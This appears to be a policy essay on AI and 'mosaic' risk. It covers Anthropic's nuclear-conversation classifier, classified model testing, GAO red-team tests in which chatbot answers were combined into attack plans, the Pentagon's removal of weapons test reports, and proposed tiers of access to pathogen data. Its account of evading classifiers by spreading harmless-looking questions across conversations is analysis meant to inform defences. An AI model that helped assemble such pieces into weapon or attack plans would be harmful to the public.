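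Whether a listed word requires referral depends on its context. A reviewer who finds "barrier" in a document about uranium production should send the document to the department, but need not if the document is about physical security. Reviewers who are unsure are not supposed to guess. The department tells them that there is no penalty for referring a harmless document, and that it would rather receive many of those than have one secret released by mistake. It says many errors happen when a reviewer sees a listed word in the right context and wrongly decides that it isn't sensitive.

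This policy suits documents better than chatbots. The reviewers read files that are already classified, where nuclear secrets are much more common than in a chatbot's traffic, so a larger share of their referrals will be justified. A false alarm also only delays a document until somebody with the right training has read it, whereas a chatbot's user expects a reply within seconds. Anthropic therefore had to build a classifier that does some of the judging the department tells its reviewers not to attempt, using context to decide whether a nuclear conversation is really a problem.

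### Can a model reveal a secret it never learned?

All of this assumes that a model might have something dangerous to reveal, which Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) call the CBRN risk from AI hypothetical and argue that it has distracted policymakers from the ways armies already use AI, such as surveillance and choosing targets. They say the networks behind current models "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets".

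They wrote the year before Anthropic announced the classifier and did not discuss it. But if they are right, a model that never saw a nuclear secret in training cannot produce one, so a classifier guarding it would protect very little. NNSA's testers could question such a model for a year and find nothing, but that would show only that nobody had put secrets into its training data.

The mosaic risk argument is that a design can be assembled without any secret input. The Livermore physicists started without secrets and produced a design that the government then classified. Zhang and Henderson report that John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student, used only public information for his paper, but the government classified it too and made it illegal to distribute. Officials evidently thought that even an undergraduate's compilation was worth keeping secret.

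Much depends on what "outside" the training data means. In the Paris experiment, no record in the training data named the city, but the distances implied it, so the answer was outside the data in one sense and inside it in another. Khlaaf and colleagues accept something similar elsewhere in their paper, warning that military capabilities may emerge from data already embedded in commercial models, including personal information that could help armies find targets. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a report based on interviews with 32 experts, likewise expect that people could use language models to draw inferences about those who look after nuclear weapons.

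If scattered personal data can be combined to identify a target, scattered physics information could plausibly be combined to work out part of a design, though a design is harder to infer and to check. GNET, a network that studies how extremists use technology, describes the danger much as the mosaic argument does, saying that the information is often already online but people lack the means to get from accessing it to using it.

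Khlaaf's argument is much stronger for the results of classified tests than for facts of nature, which a model may be able to rediscover by reasoning. So a model could work out much of the general physics and still be unable to determine whether a particular design would work.

Cleared officials could test how far a model can get toward sensitive conclusions using only public sources. They would choose several such conclusions, check that no public document states them, ask a model with its refusals switched off to reach them, and compare its answers with the classified record. They should give the same task to physicists who have a library but no model, to see how much the model adds. They would also have to count wrong answers, as in the sundial test.

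If successive models failed this test while improving at ordinary science, Khlaaf's position would look right. If models succeeded where the physicists did not, the case for safeguards like the classifier would be strong, even though the user would still have to obtain nuclear material. The officials would need computers cleared for such secrets, like the cloud system for Secret/Restricted Data that NNSA (2026) launched in June with Amazon Web Services. They could publish the success rates without publishing the questions.

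Khlaaf should welcome such a test. In a September 2026 Bloomberg interview quoted by the AI Now Institute, she said of scientific claims, "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she also criticised Anthropic for giving no false-positive rates for a separate security tool and for preventing experts from checking its claims independently. Anthropic did give a false-positive rate for the nuclear classifier, but only from the synthetic test. It announced the classifier's scores but not what NNSA's testers had found in their year with Claude, so outsiders don't know whether the classifier guards against a danger that somebody has observed or one that officials consider possible.

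### Answers that are harmless one at a time

A classifier can also classify every conversation correctly and still miss a mosaic, because permitted answers from separate conversations can add up to a forbidden one. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes covert tests run in spring 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Investigators combined chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience to produce attack plans. The office judged the plans largely viable, though it ran too few trials for statistical significance.

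Anthropic already has a system that analyzes several conversations together. In the case Anthropic described, the system cleared innocent people whom the classifier had flagged. The same approach could in principle be used to look for conversations that are worrying only in combination, but this would be harder. Anthropic would have to keep and connect more of what its users say, and it tested the classifier on invented conversations to protect their privacy.

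Officials would also have to tell the company more. An indicator for a single topic, such as weapon design, reveals only that the topic is sensitive, but an indicator for a combination has to include the pieces that matter together, which comes close to revealing the secret. Courts faced the same problem when they considered requiring agencies to explain how a harmless record would complete a mosaic. For the most sensitive combinations, the government might have to run the check on its own computers, which would give it access to private conversations. Many users would reasonably consider that access worse than the risk the check is meant to reduce.

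### Chemical and explosive threats

The nuclear partnership covers a weapon that is extremely hard to build because the material is hard to get. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that more probable attacks receive much less attention. They also argue that safety testing concentrates on a lone terrorist who makes a pandemic virus. Some AI companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but give no details on whether the same models could help with chemical weapons or improvised explosives. Virus tests cannot replace tests for these other weapons because the technical steps are different.

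Aum Shinrikyo's record supports them, since its chemical weapons killed people and its biological ones apparently did not. Amazon's trial of written plans also supports them, since the model's instructions were much better in chemistry than in biology. That trial is an exception to the complaint because it covered all four CBRN classes. Those classes don't include explosives, so a company can test for every CBRN weapon and still not test for the kind of attack that terrorists carry out most often.

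Hersman and Nelson think companies have backed away from some safety commitments partly because they lack the classified data to fulfil them. Companies do not have intelligence on what particular states and groups are trying to do. Governments have that intelligence but do not fully understand the models, and they cannot see which users are behaving suspiciously. Hersman and Nelson want teams of people with clearances on both sides. NNSA and Anthropic attempted roughly this, although the list of indicators was meant to ensure that Anthropic's staff did not need to see the secrets.

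FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with a government testing centre and released in October 2026. The questions are realistic and have both good and bad uses, but are not openly harmful. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use, and how often they answered did not depend on how the risks compared with the benefits.

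Many of the questions deserve an answer, so those answers are not evidence of wrongdoing by the models' developers. But they suggest that a model's own assessment of risk is a poor substitute for a classifier based on expert advice. Chemistry has no equivalent of the born-secret doctrine, so experts outside the government can write much of that advice without a clearance. A chemical version of the NNSA classifier would probably be easier to build than the nuclear one was.

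### Testing in secret

The US government has since extended classified testing to more companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test their models before release. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in August 2024, which CAISI later renegotiated. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can also test abilities the models would normally refuse to use. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

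In June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to develop a classified process for testing models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers only advanced cyber capabilities, not CBRN weapons. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who take part would give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order may not be used to create a licensing requirement.

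Secret tests suit nuclear weapons because only people with access to classified information can mark the answers, but this means nobody else can check the marking. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under the June order the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and do not take money from the companies whose models they would assess.

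Her proposal would also suit the nuclear classifier. NNSA supplied the indicators and example prompts, then judged whether the classifier's labels were right. A research centre with cleared staff could write new conversations without seeing the indicators, include thousands of innocent ones, and publish the error rates without revealing anything about weapons.

The government is now publishing less. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), CAISI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, and Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports on AI systems had stopped appearing. The centre, whose new name includes the words "Super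 Intelligence", receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

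## Taking unclassified information offline: weapons test reports and pathogen data

The nuclear classifier screens what people ask a model, but governments can also try to restrict access to published sources. In July 2026 the Pentagon removed 25 years of unclassified weapons test reports from public view, saying that adversaries could use AI to combine the facts in them. Earlier that year a group of scientists had proposed limiting access to some new data on dangerous viruses, so that fewer people could train a hazardous model on it. The scientists have the better case, mainly because their rules would apply before anyone publishes the data.

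### The Pentagon's test reports

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to find out whether weapons work before the armed forces buy them in quantity. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* traces the decision to the Vietnam War, when the military rushed M16 rifles to troops without fixing known jamming problems. The office reports to Congress every year, and its unclassified reports often describe a weapon's flaws.

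On 30 July 2026, Amy Henninger, the office's director, restricted access to the reports. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's explanation that adversaries could use AI "to compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American infrastructure and defence capabilities. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the government issues only after an FBI background check.

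This case concerns conventional weapons and infrastructure, not CBRN weapons. Someone who compiled the reports would learn the weaknesses of American equipment but would still need the means to exploit them. The Pentagon's statement, as reported, described what adversaries could do but gave no example of one doing it, so outsiders cannot tell how hard such a profile would be to compile or what it would contain.

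### Nine years on paper

The Pentagon had taken the same reports offline once before, after the attacks of September 2001. That removal lasted about nine years, though The Straits Times calls it brief. Sunlight Foundation's *Pentagon Weapons Test Report Harder to Get Since 9/11* (February 2010) quotes a Pentagon spokeswoman confirming that the Pentagon's weapons testing office had not posted the report online since 2001. That September, *DOT&E And The Internet* (Liang, 2010) noted that every report from 1999 to 2009 was back on the office's website.

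Tom Christie, who directed the office from July 2001 to January 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking had been "why advertise that our weapons don't work". A report that a weapon fails can help an enemy without being combined with other information, so this is not a mosaic argument. Christie's remark also doesn't make clear whether officials were more worried about enemies or about embarrassment, since the same finding could cause both problems. Christie himself wanted the reports back online, and pointed out that the law already lets the office put anything too sensitive in a classified version.

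During those years reporters and the public could still get a printed copy, and watchdog groups posted parts of the report on their own websites. In January 2010 Bloomberg reported the office's finding that the Joint Strike Fighter, now called the F-35, was far behind its test schedule. The removal therefore slowed public scrutiny but did not end it. It probably hindered foreign intelligence services even less, since they had more reason than most readers to seek out a copy. The Pentagon's new policy is stricter because it reserves the reports for authorised personnel.

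Officials also tried to restrict the reports during the Biden administration by marking them "controlled unclassified information". They gave up after a public backlash, according to Responsible Statecraft. The worry about AI may still be justified, but attempts to limit access predate it, which is a reason to ask for evidence.

### What Congress has asked for

Two laws seem to forbid the removal. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that campaigns for public access to the reports, quotes a statute that requires the office to give Congress an unclassified annual report free of dissemination controls. It also quotes one that requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must send to Congress. Greg Williams, POGO's defence policy director, called the language "extraordinarily plain". The Pentagon has not publicly explained how it reads these laws,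 and no court seems to have ruled on the question.

In a letter dated 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what analysis the removal was based on and when the reports would return, and requested an answer by 26 August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Warren also told Bloomberg that hiding reports of malfunctions could lead to service members' deaths. At Henninger's nomination hearing in 2025, Warren asked her to promise that the reports would inform the public as much as possible, and Henninger agreed, "to the maximum extent possible".

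As of mid-November 2026, the Pentagon does not seem to have answered the letter publicly or restored the reports. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will control the defence committees from January 2027. The senior Democrats on nearly all the armed services subcommittees are in line to chair them. Warren and Norcross are each the senior Democrat on a subcommittee, so they may be able to hold hearings on the question.

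### From open data to security reviews

Between the two removals, federal policy moved towards publishing more. The 2013 memorandum from the White House budget office made open, machine-readable data the default for government agencies and left each agency to consider the mosaic effect before each release. The OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019, required the budget office to consider the same risk in its guidance.

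President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, applied this idea to AI and weapons. It gave a council of agencies' chief data officers 270 days to write guidelines for security reviews, including reviews of federal data that could help someone develop CBRN weapons or autonomous tools for cyberattacks. Agencies then had 180 days to review all the data in their inventories and address the most serious CBRN risks, such as the use of the data to train AI systems. Agencies had to go back over data they already held, which made this a much bigger task than the one the memorandum had set, but it was also better defined because reviewers knew which harm to look for.

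If the council used all its time, the agencies' deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after President Trump revoked the order. Some agencies may have finished early, but no public account of what the reviews found seems to exist. Figures for how many datasets officials examined, and how many they thought dangerous, would have been the first real measure of mosaic risk in government data.

The 2019 Act, including its wording on combined data, survived the revocation, but it sets no deadline for a CBRN review and does not mention AI. The revoked order had also called for the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study AI and biological risk. The Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) came out after the revocation. It describes federal guidance that favours putting publicly funded research data in open repositories, as far as privacy and the protection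 of sensitive data allow. Meanwhile, the Trump administration started the Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets. Officials deciding which biological data is too hazardous to publish therefore have a general instruction to consider security but little help in applying it.

### Five levels of pathogen data

The proposal for pathogen data is mainly about specialised biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. Developers excluded viral proteins from the training data of ESM3, which designs proteins, and excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and people) from that of Evo 2, which works with whole genomes. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University told Axios in February 2026 that developers were making "their best guess" about what to exclude, because experts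 had given them no guidance. She also described the concern that someone else can download such a model and train it on the missing data if that data is still on the web (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

Pannu and eleven colleagues proposed a remedy in the journal *Science*. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, call for biosecurity data levels. The fullest public description of the levels is in a companion paper by some of the same people. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort data by what a model could learn from it:

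| Level | What a model could learn | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biology | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Checks on who the researcher is |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use |
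| 4 | How variants of possible pandemic viruses become more dangerous than the known natural forms | Screening in advance |

These levels are unrelated to the biosafety levels that laboratories use, despite their similar names. At the lower levels, researchers could still download data, while its custodians would keep logs and watch for unusual activity. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would use a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved users run their programs on the data and staff check the results before anything leaves. Operators would not release the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material. English researchers already study patients' health records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY, but they don't use it to train large AI models.

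Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. A lead scientist would classify a project's data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would review the decision within a guaranteed time. The Board would handle the most worrying experiments itself. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. The Board would cover only newly created data. If Congress is slow to act, a research funder such as the National Institutes of Health could write a first version for its own grant holders.

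Support for the framework is narrower than Axios reported. Axios said that more than 100 researchers had endorsed it, but Bloomfield and colleagues say these researchers endorsed data controls in general, at a conference, and that the framework's levels are an attempt to work out the details.

### Copies that already exist

The Pentagon's removal does little to protect the old reports. POGO found that the office had taken down the links but not the files, which anyone with the address or a search engine could still find on the same public website on 17 August. POGO then put copies in its own archive. GlobalSecurity.org, a private website, also carries the DOT&E report for 2004. An adversary interested in American weapons has also had years to save copies of the other reports.

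Withholding future reports could protect more than removing existing ones, because future reports will describe current faults and nobody has copied them yet. A defence official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether they will be public. If security is the real concern, that decision matters more than the removals, but withholding future reports would also conflict most directly with the publishing laws.

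Much of the level 1 data on pathogens has also been public for a long time. The Belfer Center describes three major databases, run from the United States, Japan and Europe, that share viral sequences with anyone. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave existing data alone. They expect new data to matter more, particularly laboratory measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, because producing them takes money and expertise. New data can be restricted before anyone has a copy, whereas removing the Pentagon's old reports affects only people who have not already saved them.

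### How much does each piece add?

The mosaic argument is strongest when related facts are scattered and hard to recognise, but in the test reports they are grouped together and easy to recognise. The government had already done most of the selecting and published the result every year. The office arranges the reports by programme, so a reader interested in one aircraft has at most 25 yearly entries to compare. A person could do that in a few days without AI.

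AI would help more with combining the reports with budget papers, news stories and contractors' websites. The Pentagon could reasonably have argued in its statement that official test results can confirm what might otherwise be only a guess. Suppose a trade magazine hints that a new army truck overheats, and a test report confirms it. Without the report, an adversary would have to decide whether to trust the magazine. Withholding the report might therefore make the whole profile less reliable, even if most of its facts came from elsewhere.

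The Pentagon has not shown how large this effect is. It could find out by testing a model on a few weapons, with and without the reports.

Researchers have already made such comparisons with biological data. Leaving viral proteins out of ESM3's training noticeably reduced its scores on virus-related tests, and Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how well human viruses would function. When some of the researchers who proposed the data levels trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had excluded, it improved on tests involving human viruses. These results are good evidence that the data affects the models' performance. But high scores on a computer test don't show that someone could make a dangerous virus, which would still take skilled laboratory work. Trained biologists are best placed to use such a model, so the controls address a different danger from the one researchers measured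 in trials with novices.

These experiments also removed whole categories of data at once, so they don't show what a single new dataset adds. That matters for the rules because Bloomfield and colleagues suggest the Board should consider the quantity of data as well as its type. If the Board restricted collections of more than 10,000 measurements, three laboratories working independently could each publish 4,000 and together exceed the limit without breaking the rule. Officials had the same trouble deciding how many missile silos a list could include before it became secret. To prevent this, the Board would have to add up what everyone had published, which is harder than reviewing one project at a time.

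### Who loses access?

Military, government and contractor staff can still apply for the card needed to read the test reports. This lets weapons makers, but not the taxpayers who fund the weapons, read about the faults. Congress should still receive the reports, as the law requires, but its members would have less help from journalists and independent analysts in judging them. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense told Military Times that losing the reports would leave Congress with much less information for deciding how to buy weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). He cited the planned Golden Dome missile defence system as an example of a project that needs more scrutiny.

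The loss is greater because the office has shrunk, and outsiders who can read its reports can catch some of what a small staff misses. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut its authorised civilian staff from 126 to 30 and its budget by nearly 80 percent. The number of weapons programmes it oversees then fell from 265 to 173 by the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) count, or from 251 to 152 by POGO's. The GAO found that the remaining staff had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and warned of a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults.

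In the same year, defence officials also blocked the Government Accountability Office's annual report on the F-35, for the first time in more than 20 years, by labelling it controlled unclassified information. The test reports and the auditors' assessments had been the public's main sources on how major weapons programmes were going. Each removal may look minor to the official who makes it, because other sources exist, but the public loses much more when several disappear together.

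The pathogen proposal is meant to preserve access for legitimate researchers, though with checks and potentially serious delays. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves report that the National Institutes of Health committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary. Secure systems with enough computing power for AI would also be expensive, so the plan depends on Congress paying for one that small laboratories can use.

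Delay would do the most harm at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, notes that scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were measuring how the virus bound to human cells, and vaccine companies were using such results to choose designs. Much of that work might have fallen into level 3 or 4. Under the proposal in the *Science* article, expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to act before anyone knew there would be a pandemic.

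An automatic exception would be faster. Restrictions could lapse as soon as a public health agency reported unexplained human infections with a new virus, and the panel could then decide whether to restore them. This also has a drawback, because any data that scientists published in the meantime would stay public after the outbreak ended. Lifting restrictions by mistake still seems better than keeping them by mistake, since a delay could slow a vaccine that people already need, while misuse of the data would require someone with the intent and a capable laboratory.

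Data controls would also not affect existing models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a complementary plan from the biosecurity group NTI|bio to set conditions for using biological AI tools based on each tool's risk. The plan could cover a closed tool trained on old public data, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Can anyone check the claim?

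The Pentagon can already classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it says the compilation would do harm. An official would have to state what the combined facts reveal that the separate ones do not, and describe the damage. DOT&E avoided that step by moving unclassified reports behind a login. It had apparently seen no such danger in a related document shortly before. Its *Publications* page showed that officials had approved its list of the programmes it oversees for public release on 21 May 2026, ten weeks before the reports disappeared. By August that list also required a card.

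The armed services committees could test the claim without revealing anything to an adversary by asking the Pentagon for a sample profile in a closed hearing, with each fact traced to its source. They could then see which facts came only from the test reports. Mosaic claims are generally hard to disprove, but this one is specific enough to examine. If the Pentagon could not produce a sample profile, Congress would have good reason to order the reports back online.

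Without such a test, outsiders can only guess at motives. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center told Responsible Statecraft that the secrecy was "proof positive" that American weapons are "garbage". His claim goes too far, because an office with excellent results could give the same reason for hiding them. But so could officials who want to avoid embarrassment, and the reason would fit almost any technical document. Agencies sometimes explain even less. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) reports that in July the nuclear agency released an unclassified summary of a study on ageing plutonium with every word blacked out. The public could read the summaries of two earlier studies. The group asks whether the new study undermined the agency's case for an expensive programme to make new weapon cores, which outsiders can't determine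 from the redacted summary.

The case for the data levels is easier to check, and it could be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses. They assume that a model can acquire an ability only from closely related data, and in particular that genetic sequences alone contain too little information about how a virus behaves. They acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, a model could infer from level 1 data much of what levels 3 and 4 are meant to protect, just as a language model might infer facts that a filter removed from its training text. Researchers can test the assumption by training models with and without each kind of data, and the Board would regularly revise its rules based on the results.

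A scientist who disagreed with the Board could also appeal. The Pentagon has offered no such procedure to people who want the test reports. They could request the reports under FOIA, and to refuse, the Pentagon would have to find an exemption that covers unclassified documents it had published for years. It may struggle to find one under current law, but in July it asked Congress for a new power to withhold controlled unclassified information, which could provide the exemption.
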